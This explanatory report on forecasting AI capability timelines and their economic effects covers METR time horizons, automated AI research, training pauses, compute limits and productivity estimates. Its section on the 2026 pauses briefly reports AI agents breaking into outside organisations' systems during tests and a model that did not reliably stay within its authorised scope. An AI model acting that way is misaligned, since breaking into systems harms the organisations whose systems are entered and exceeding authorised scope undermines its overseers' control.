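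Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the full title, they also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". They included tasks estimated to take humans much longer, and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

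METR has also tried measuring AI capability in money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget up to which an AI agent achieves more per dollar than a person. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six models, each allowed up to $10,000 a run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. Unlike a pass mark, this measure gives partial credit and includes the cost of experiments. But it is too new to show a trend, the results come from one contest that volunteers had already optimised heavily, and METR considers its figure for human costs very uncertain.

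### Tests that wear out

Test scores can show a trend in AI capability only while better models still score measurably higher. Sarma and colleagues note that leading tests often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum. The best score on FrontierMath had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. It can rise by only 6 more points, however much better models become at mathematics, so a forecaster who fits a line to the last few results will see a slowdown caused by the test's upper limit.

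Flawed questions can keep the highest achievable score well below 100 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole set, had test cases that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and failed all the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. Respondents to Epoch's survey had expected a score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025. Their forecast was too high partly because they assumed that the test worked, and not only because they were too optimistic about AI.

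Test questions can also end up in a model's training data. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Several model families scored some points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old set. The strongest models lost very little. This affects a trend most when newer models were trained on more of the answers than older ones, because the forecaster then mistakes the extra exposure for an improvement in skill.

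Epoch's index combines many tests, so it is less vulnerable to any one bad test. Developers can still inflate their scores by training for the popular tests it includes. A forecaster can check for this by comparing how fast scores rise on private or newly written questions and on old public ones.

### Whether present methods are enough

A projection to 2028 or 2030 assumes that the methods behind current models will keep producing gains. The case for this is based on scaling. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, with a tenfold increase cutting the error by about 11 per cent. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. They estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, or a thousandfold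 in three years. By the 2020 rule, a thousandfold increase would cut the error by about 29 per cent.

Nobody has a comparable rule for how lower prediction error translates into useful work. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability will grow exponentially along with computing power or only by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in computing power. They note that simple scaling laws sometimes break down, and they think the current approach could reach its limits by the end of the decade. They also think developers may overcome a shortage of training text by having models learn from data they generate in simulations and in the real world.

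Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that large language models can reach human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting, so models trained on it never learn how the physical world behaves or how to plan in it. In talks since 2023 he has also argued that errors compound. If a model makes an error at 1 per cent of steps and never recovers, it will correctly finish a 100-step job 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step job almost never.

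In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to what people infer from METR's chart. He points out that the chart is based on models succeeding half the time, which is far from reliable, and that the tasks are all software development. He also thinks much of the recent gain probably came from tools added around the model, such as programs that run and check its code, and so does not show that making models larger will be enough to keep improving them.

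Progress continued through 2026, which counts against predictions of an early plateau. The argument that errors compound over long tasks is also much weaker now, at least for software. Jobs that take a person two days involve many steps, and models could not finish half of them without noticing and fixing most of their mistakes. The year's results have much less bearing on LeCun's argument about the physical world, because nearly all of them concern text, code and mathematics.

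Marcus's point about tools is still open. A forecaster who projects ability from computing power needs to know which part of a system improved, even if a ministry buying the whole system does not, because gains from adding a code checker may be largely one-off. If recent progress depends on checkable answers, gains should also be fast in programming and mathematics and slower where success is a matter of judgement. METR's November results fit that pattern. Models in that round were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this did not surprise him. Still, one round of weak results can't show that judgement isn't improving, and models were once equally poor at mathematics.

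According to the same Russian report, OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one said that a coding agent had suggested important ideas. A forecaster can project software and mathematics from the trend with moderate confidence. For everything else, she can treat the trend's continuation as an assumption and assign it a probability. She can do this without deciding whether LeCun or the believers in scaling are right.

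### Reliability, messy work and physical tasks

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Each comes with clear instructions, and a computer can score nearly all of them. METR found that models succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin stresses other differences that Kwa and colleagues had already listed: the model doesn't have to deal with anyone else, it can usually waste resources, and a mistake seldom does lasting harm. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't do a tidy two-day task is unlikely to manage a messy one.

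OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research work, agents working alone completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. In October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

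A forecaster can fit METR's type of curve to these four percentages, taking the middle of each range of task lengths. This gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. That pace is close to METR's trend, but the horizon itself is several times shorter than METR's 16 hours for a model from the spring. The 80 per cent horizon barely moved, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, but this result is much less reliable because it extends the curves to tasks far shorter than any in the two groups. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

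Naam used more of the data and adjusted for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He also gets a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability for OpenAI, and 9 minutes for Google. Projections from test scores gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. If the real-world horizon doubles every four months, as fast as the one on tests, it would take about 20 months to grow 33-fold. Naam's more serious claim is that it grows more slowly, which widens the gap. OpenAI's records cover less than a year, which is too short to settle this. Until more companies publish such records, forecasts of what AI can do reliably inside a firm should start from the lower figures and allow for slower growth.

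A year-long job differs from a two-day one in more than length, because people usually do it in teams and learn partway through that the goal was wrong or that a client has changed her mind. METR notes that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, because the people it timed came to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire. Someone who already knows the project might finish in a fraction of the time.

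METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other fields, including ordinary computer use and self-driving. Horizons were growing exponentially there too, but the horizon for Tesla's driving software doubled only about 0.6 times a year. Seven doublings at that rate take nearly 12 years, compared with 28 months in the central case for software. If both rates held, AI could complete year-long programming jobs in 2028, while the horizon for driving would have doubled little more than once.

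## Allowing for feedback, pauses and forecasts that change behaviour

All these dates assume that the doubling times hold. AI systems could shorten them by taking over AI research, while pauses in training or shortages of chips and electricity could lengthen them. Forecasts can also shorten or lengthen them, because investors, rivals and governments act on what they expect.

### How much automated research would add

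Suppose machines do a share f of AI research instantly and the rest takes as long as before. The research then takes 1 − f of the old time, so by Amdahl's law it goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If f is 26 per cent, research goes 1.35 times as fast, and if f is 80 per cent, it goes 5 times as fast.

Anthropic has published both percentages, but neither is f. It estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the model "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The supervisor still spends time on the task, and Anthropic found no area of research where Claude worked fully on its own. However quickly someone designs an experiment, it also has to run on chips. The 80 per cent is the share of Anthropic's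 new code that Claude writes. As that share grew, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The 26 per cent could also understate the effect, because it excludes tasks where Claude does a lot of the work under close direction. With those included, the share is over 90 per cent. Suppose Claude makes the 26 per cent three times as fast and another 64 per cent one and a half times as fast, and doesn't affect the last 10 per cent. The work then takes 61 per cent of the old time, so research goes 1.6 times as fast. If Claude sped up only the tasks it leads, research would go 1.2 times as fast.

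Anthropic also had its own product, Claude, rate how far AI had automated each kind of task in a sample of about 15,000 tasks from its July records, according to a Chinese press report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Surveying staff is not clearly better. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

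According to OpenAI figures in a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced, daily spending on coding agents by the company's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. This spending shows that researchers use the agents heavily, but the agents could still be saving them little time.

### Whether progress would feed on itself

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from a fixed amount of automation. For acceleration to sustain itself, each new model must also speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even if the company adds no staff or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong this feedback has to be.

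The economists start by observing that improvements get harder to find. Developers have roughly tripled the efficiency of their training methods each year, but they have also had to roughly triple their research effort each year. For AI to replace that growth in effort, a tripling of efficiency would have to produce models good enough to triple research effort by themselves. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, so the economists calculate that each point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

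The economists estimate that the actual gain is about 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the economists spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude model of February 2025, when coding tools gave no clear benefit. At that rate, 7 points would not quite double research effort, so progress would slow unless the company kept hiring people and buying chips.

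Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply less than twice. The fourfold productivity estimate could account for much of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains are spread over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger.

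Another estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, that efficiency is growing tenfold a year, could reverse the result. If research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent a point, and 9 per cent would exceed it. The published data therefore can't show whether the loop is far too weak or already strong enough. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

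Newer evidence favours those who expect acceleration. Anthropic had previously found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but in November it acknowledged that the pace might be twice that of 2024 and 2025, according to *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, a post by the commentator Woodhouse. METR's report on the company reached a similar figure and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the speed-up in late 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, and f in the simple formula would be 44 per cent.

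A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic was also adding staff and chips. METR's calculation also depends on Anthropic's internal index. Noahpinion summarises an economic argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each further unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. Dwarkesh Patel, also quoted there, replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from useless to outstanding in about three years by persistently working through easy gains. Both could be right if AI quickly uses up the easy improvements and progress then slows.

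The four-month doubling time already includes whatever help AI gave researchers up to early 2026, so she should add only further changes to her forecast to avoid counting the same effect twice. A simple method is to assume each doubling takes a fixed percentage less or more time than the one before. The table applies this to the seven doublings from two days of work to a year, starting in March 2026 with a first doubling of four months.

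| Each doubling, compared with the previous one | Months to a work-year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent shorter | 21 | December 2027 |
| The same | 28 | July 2028 |
| 10 per cent longer | 38 | May 2029 |

If the doublings kept getting 10 per cent shorter for ever, infinitely many would fit into 40 months, and the time horizon would be infinite in July 2029. Genewein and colleagues explain that in real systems, frictions usually slow such growth into an S-curve long before that point. Nobody knows when this slowdown would begin in AI research, so the first row is useful for a few doublings at most. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to come first in work that computers can easily check, so the forecaster should not apply the fast row to office work in general.

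### The pauses of 2026

After AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, their developers slowed down. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In late September OpenAI announced a broader halt covering its most capable models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026). It also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

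In September Dario Amodei called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace themselves, while Mark Zuckerberg wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators.

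Since October, independent checking has advanced further than any shared slowdown. METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and the companies that signed the White House accord set dates for audits, but the accord does not limit how fast they train models. In November the safety researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi still described collective action to limit the pace as only a possibility.

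These events affect different forecasts. A shelved release delays deployment, but the developer can still use the model in its own research. Two weeks is about one-eighth of a four-month doubling time, so a two-week stop in all progress would leave the time horizon about 8 per cent lower than it would have been. If only one company stops, the date when some company first reaches a milestone may not change at all. The Next Web reports that Anthropic, which argues for a pause that outsiders could verify, says a pause by one laboratory would simply change who leads, so several laboratories in several countries would have to take part.

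### What a one-year pause does to the median

A forecaster might have a median date of the end of 2028 for some milestone. She then gives a 30 per cent chance to a pause that would bind every leading developer for the whole of 2027 and delay the milestone by exactly a year. For each date, she multiplies the chance without a pause by 0.7 and the chance with one by 0.3, and adds the results.

| Milestone reached by the end of | No pause | One-year pause | Combined forecast |
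|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20 per cent | 0 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 2028 | 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 2029 | 70 per cent | 50 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 2030 | 80 per cent | 70 per cent | 77 per cent |

If the chances rise evenly within each year, the combined forecast reaches 50 per cent in May 2029, about five months later than before. The delay is longer than 30 per cent of 12 months, or 3.6 months, because the chances rise more slowly after 2028. A 60 per cent chance of a pause delays the median by about eight months, and a 10 per cent chance delays it by less than two.

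Judging by events in 2026, a 30 per cent chance of a long pause is probably too high. The stoppages with a stated length lasted weeks, each company decided for itself whether to stop, and the American president opposed new limits. A long pause might also delay AI by less than its own length, because researchers could still improve their methods on paper while chips accumulated. If developers recovered half the lost time, a 30 per cent chance of a pause would delay the median forecast date by only about two months.

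The calculation also assumes that a pause is equally likely whether progress is fast or slow. But a dangerous new ability would make governments more willing to stop training, so pauses are more likely when the milestone is about to arrive early. The forecaster should therefore reduce the chance for 2027 by more than the table does and change the chances for later years by less.

### Chips, memory, power and money

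According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks energy and chip shortages are unlikely to stall progress, because progress has not visibly levelled off so far. That is weak evidence about 2029, since companies order chips and power years before they train the models that use them.

Local opposition is one limit. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend roughly $760 billion in 2026 alone, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), so cancellations have so far removed a small part of the total. Memory and electricity may be harder to replace. In October 2025 SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, said it had already sold its entire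 output for 2026. New grid connections and gas turbines can take several years to obtain.

Money will probably run short too. If spending of $760 billion kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the past rate that Genewein and colleagues use, it would reach nearly $12 trillion in 2029, about a third of American GDP.

A forecaster can estimate the effect by changing one of their three yearly growth factors, which multiply to 11.25 before rounding. If investment stops growing, the product falls to 4.5. Seven doublings of the time horizon then take 45 months instead of 28, assuming each tenfold increase in effective computing power brings the same number of doublings.

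The delay could be much longer, because better methods may need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If a shortage of chips also slowed efficiency growth to 1.5-fold a year, the same seven doublings would take about seven years. Faster automated research wouldn't fully make up for this, since its experiments also need chips.

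### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

Reflexivity is the effect of a forecast on the thing it forecasts, and Moore's Law is the best-documented technological case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. From the 1990s the chip industry published shared roadmaps of what each kind of equipment had to achieve, and by which year, to keep up that pace. Firms that made the machines for printing circuits could invest early because they expected chipmakers to be ready to buy. Moore later called his law more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies believed they would lose business if they fell behind it.

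Keeping to that schedule became steadily harder. The Korea Times cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Companies evidently kept adding researchers partly because they expected the doublings to continue. But nobody can observe how fast chips would have improved without Moore's prediction, and physical limits slowed progress despite that expectation. Processor clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s, and the industry ended its worldwide roadmap in 2016.

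AI forecasts can raise money in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues note that the laboratories' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. If a bold forecast raises growth in investment from 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year, seven doublings take 26 months instead of 28, by the method used for chip shortages. If disappointed investors reduce growth to 1.5-fold, the doublings take about 35 months. A forecast can also hurry rivals, including armies, that don't want to be the last to adopt a powerful system.

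A self-defeating forecast makes the predicted outcome less likely. Before 2000, engineers warned that old software would misread dates in the new year, and companies and governments spent heavily on repairs. Few serious failures followed, which some people took as proof that the warnings had been exaggerated. Warnings about AI could similarly prompt rules. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even the Trump administration, which had favoured few restrictions, reacted to Claude Mythos with new policies.

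Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 is 40 per cent if the government does nothing and 10 per cent if it adopts strict rules. The government will adopt them if, and only if, a trusted forecaster publishes a figure of 30 per cent or more. The true chance will then be 10 per cent if she publishes 30 or more and 40 per cent if she publishes anything lower, so no single figure she publishes can be right.

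Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that this problem can disappear if people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast. If the chance that the government acts equals whatever figure she publishes, a forecast of 31 per cent is correct, because 0.31 × 10 plus 0.69 × 40 is about 31. But she will rarely know how the government would react, so she should publish the two conditional forecasts, 40 per cent without the rules and 10 per cent with them. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, because an official told only that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether she could change it.

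A forecast can both hasten and delay what it predicts. A prediction of very powerful AI by 2028 may attract investors, who speed up development, and alarm legislators, who slow it down. To judge the net effect, a forecaster has to consider who is likely to believe the prediction and how soon they could act. Investors can usually act faster than legislatures, so a bold forecast is more likely to speed up development at first.

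### Forecasters with something to sell

Many people who publish AI forecasts gain or lose from what others believe. In the months before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research, a figure investors could read as a sign of future profits. A leading company can also benefit from calling for caution, because a slowdown that binds everyone preserves its advantage. Some sceptics have a stake too. Yann LeCun, for example, left Meta in 2025 to start a company that pursues a different approach to AI.

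Forecasters with a stake in the outcome can still be accurate. Company leaders see models months before anyone else, and Amodei's prediction that Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's appears to have been right. thezvi criticises people who changed their timelines only after METR's report, even though Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. But executives' speeches deserve less weight than their companies' spending, since a founder can gain from high expectations long before anyone learns whether they were justified.

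As with a ministry's strategy papers, the forecaster should ask how likely the speaker would be to make the same statement if it were false. Suppose she gives a company a 30 per cent chance of automating most of its research by the end of 2028, and its chief executive then says that it will. If he would say so 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 60 per cent of the time when it is false, her estimate should rise only to 39 per cent. Suppose instead that the prediction comes from an outside evaluator who works inside the company but has no financial stake in it. If the evaluator would make it 70 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, the forecaster's estimate should rise from 30 to 60 per cent.

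OpenAI gave up expected sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. By the same standard, that makes its account of the model's failures in safety tests more credible than a claim at a product launch that a model is close to AGI.

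## Turning a capability forecast into an economic one

Suppose the central projection is right and AI can complete year-long programming jobs by July 2028. The budget official still doesn't know what this will add to output in 2035. She has to estimate how much of the economy's work such systems could do, how much of that work they would be cost-effective for, and how much money using them would save. She multiplies these estimates together, so small errors in each can combine into a large one. The product is the gain in total factor productivity, from which she can work out the effects on GDP, jobs and the distribution of income.

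### From tasks to productivity

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, published the best-known calculation of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took an estimate that AI could help with about 20 per cent of American work, measured by value, and assumed that within ten years its use would pay on 23 per cent of that. This leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks. One experiment on writing and another on customer support had found labour savings of 40 and 14 per cent, and he used the average, 27. Labour accounts for a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving on their total cost is about 14.4 per cent:

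> 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He considered even this too high, because the experiments behind it covered tasks where it is easy to tell good work from bad. Allowing for harder tasks lowered his estimate to less than 0.53 per cent.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives Acemoglu's result as 0.71 per cent, the figure in an earlier draft, and contrasts it with a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP grows 18 per cent a year. It calls this a 25-fold difference, but Acemoglu's figure covers a decade, so the yearly difference is about 250-fold.

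The next table changes Acemoglu's inputs one at a time, then raises three of them together.

| Assumption | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.66 per cent |
| AI can help with 50 per cent of tasks instead of 20 | 1.7 per cent |
| Its use pays on 60 per cent of those instead of 23 | 1.7 per cent |
| It saves 50 per cent of labour cost instead of 27 | 1.2 per cent |
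| It saves only 10 per cent of labour cost | 0.25 per cent |
| All three higher values together | 8.0 per cent |

All three higher values are defensible. The 2023 study that supplied Acemoglu's exposure figure put the share of exposed tasks at about half once programmers build software around the models. His 23 per cent came from research on image recognition, which has different costs from language models. Labour savings could reach 50 per cent if agents do whole jobs, or fall to 10 per cent if someone has to check everything they do. The last row gives about 0.8 points a year, eight times what CBO allows for. That is within the range of 0.5 to 1.3 points that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated, as reported in the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

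The method counts only savings on work that people already do, and better inputs can't fix that. Applied to the internet in 1990, it would have counted the savings on postage but missed the new activities the internet made possible. In Hindustan Times' *Meet the world’s top AI-pilled economists*, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that the gains look small because Acemoglu assumes AI will not do anything new.

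GDP usually rises by more than productivity, because more productive firms also invest more. In the standard growth model, the eventual rise in GDP equals the productivity gain divided by labour's share of income, which is about 55 per cent in the United States. Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.66 per cent then implies a rise in GDP of about 1.2 per cent, and the gain in the last row implies about 14 per cent, although part of that would come after the ten years.

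The effect on jobs depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for a legal contract by a quarter, and the price falls in proportion. If each 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by about half a per cent, law firms will need 13 per cent fewer hours of work. If it raises sales by 1 per cent, they will need the same number of hours, and if it raises sales by 2 per cent, they will need a third more. The same capability can therefore shrink one occupation and enlarge another, and forecasters can't determine which from benchmarks.

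### What would make growth explosive

Economists usually call growth explosive when it is around ten times as fast as today's, or 20 to 30 per cent a year. Acemoglu's calculation can't produce growth this fast, because it stops once firms have made their savings. Discover's *AI Will Drive Explosive Growth in the Global Economy* explains the assumption that can produce it. An economy can use its earnings to build more factories, power stations and computers, but not to make more workers, so the number of people limits growth. That limit would disappear if AI could replace people in nearly all work.

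Suppose a machine costs $50,000, lasts five years and does $100,000 worth of work a year without human help. If its owners reinvest a fifth of that output, they can buy 0.4 new machines a year for each existing one, while 0.2 wear out. The stock of machines and their output then grow by 20 per cent a year. If the machines also do research that cuts their own cost by a fifth each year, growth rises to 30 per cent in the second year and about 42 per cent in the third. But the result depends heavily on the price. At $100,000 each, the new machines would only replace those that wore out, so output would not grow.

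The main objection is that production has weak links, tasks that limit total output however well the other tasks go. Charles Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. If machines did a share of all work instantly and for free, and people moved to the remaining tasks, Amdahl's law would limit the gain in output just as it limits the speed-up of AI research. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited free software of the present kind would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

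| Share of work that machines do free | Output, compared with before | Extra growth a year, if the change takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 3.5 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | 12 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 100 times | 26 per cent |

Explosive growth requires machines to do almost all work, including the jobs that are hardest to automate. A forecast that AI will do 90 per cent of office work by 2030 would not imply explosive growth, because much of the economy consists of nursing, building, driving and repair.

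In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much weak links have held back growth since the 1950s. They found that within single tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automation's main benefit is therefore to move more of an economy's work to whatever improves fastest. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

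The same model's projections vary enormously with the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, 4 per cent is about 0.3 points a year, several times Acemoglu's figure but still small. In the fastest scenario, where everything improves like computer chips, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then. Jones and Tonetti mark their paper as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

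A calibration on seventy years of data is better evidence than a hypothetical machine, but it reflects how hard the remaining tasks were to automate with the machines of those decades. If AI learns to adapt to awkward work as people do, bottlenecks that lasted for generations could disappear quickly. The budget official can reasonably treat double-digit growth before 2035 as unlikely, because it would require very large numbers of robots, as well as software, within nine years.

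### Why output lags behind use

American power companies began selling electricity from central stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and the share did not pass half until 1919. At first, owners simply replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out new, single-storey factories around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. American output per hour rose by about 3 per cent a year only in the late 1990s and early 2000s, decades after large firms had bought their first computers, and then its growth slowed again (Taipei Times, 2026).

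Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why measured productivity can fall at first. Firms that adopt a new technology spend time redesigning their work and training staff. Statisticians count that time as labour but mostly miss the know-how it creates. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. The firm assigns ten of them to reorganise the work for two years, so annual output drops to 90. Then all 100 return to production with better methods and make 115 units a year. Official figures will show productivity falling by 10 per cent and later rising by 28 per cent, although the real improvement is 15 per cent.

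However, someone who expects large gains can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing year as part of the dip. A forecaster who relies on it should say in advance how long the dip will last and what she expects to see during it, such as heavy spending on training and reorganisation.

In 2026, the gap between AI use and output is easiest to see in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases rose by only 30 per cent, Amdahl's law implies that coding was about 36 per cent of the work of producing a release. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. The rest of the work includes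 deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. This calculation assumes that all the extra code was useful. If much of it was padding, coding could be a larger share of the work.

The length of the lag affects the 2035 forecast as much as some of the inputs to productivity do. Suppose the 8 per cent gain becomes technically possible in 2028 and then spreads evenly. If the spread takes 20 years, as AI Frontiers says it did for computers, about 2.8 per cent will have arrived by 2035. A ten-year spread gives 5.6 per cent, and a 40-year spread, as with electricity, gives 1.4 per cent. Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth for a decade, assumes that investors will pay to remove obstacles wherever that is profitable. AI might also speed up its own adoption by handling paperwork for regulators. But buying better software does not let a hospital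 change liability law, insurance codes or medical licensing, all of which AI Frontiers lists as obstacles.

### What the data show so far

American labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to Taipei Times, below the five-year average of 1.94 per cent that Karger and colleagues use as their starting point. Total factor productivity has grown by about 1 per cent a year, so productivity does not appear to be booming on either measure.

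Even if AI is raising productivity growth, national figures will show it clearly before 2035 only if the effect is large. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year by about 1 percentage point around its average. An analyst who knew the old average exactly would need about 16 years of data to be reasonably sure that AI had added half a point to annual growth. Confirming an extra tenth of a point, the amount CBO allows for, would take about 400 years of data.

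Evidence on particular jobs can show effects sooner, but economists disagree about what it means. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update puts employment of these young workers 19 per cent below that of their peers, though its title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which would fit firms replacing beginners with fewer, more experienced staff.

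Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, so something else may be responsible. Two other studies that Karger and colleagues review found that the mix of American occupations had hardly changed, and that wages in exposed sectors had not fallen even where employment lagged. According to the Hindustan Times, the timing also counts against AI as the cause, because the decline would have to have begun with the first version of ChatGPT, which was far too weak to replace anyone. The average unemployment rate in rich countries is about what it was when that version came out.

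The Danish study is probably the most informative of these because it compares firms that use AI with firms that don't, but Denmark is small and the study's data end before agents became good at long tasks. The official can say with some confidence that AI had not caused large job losses by mid-2026, but she can't infer that it won't cause them later, because the figures would look the same if firms were still reorganising.

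### The survey of economists and AI specialists

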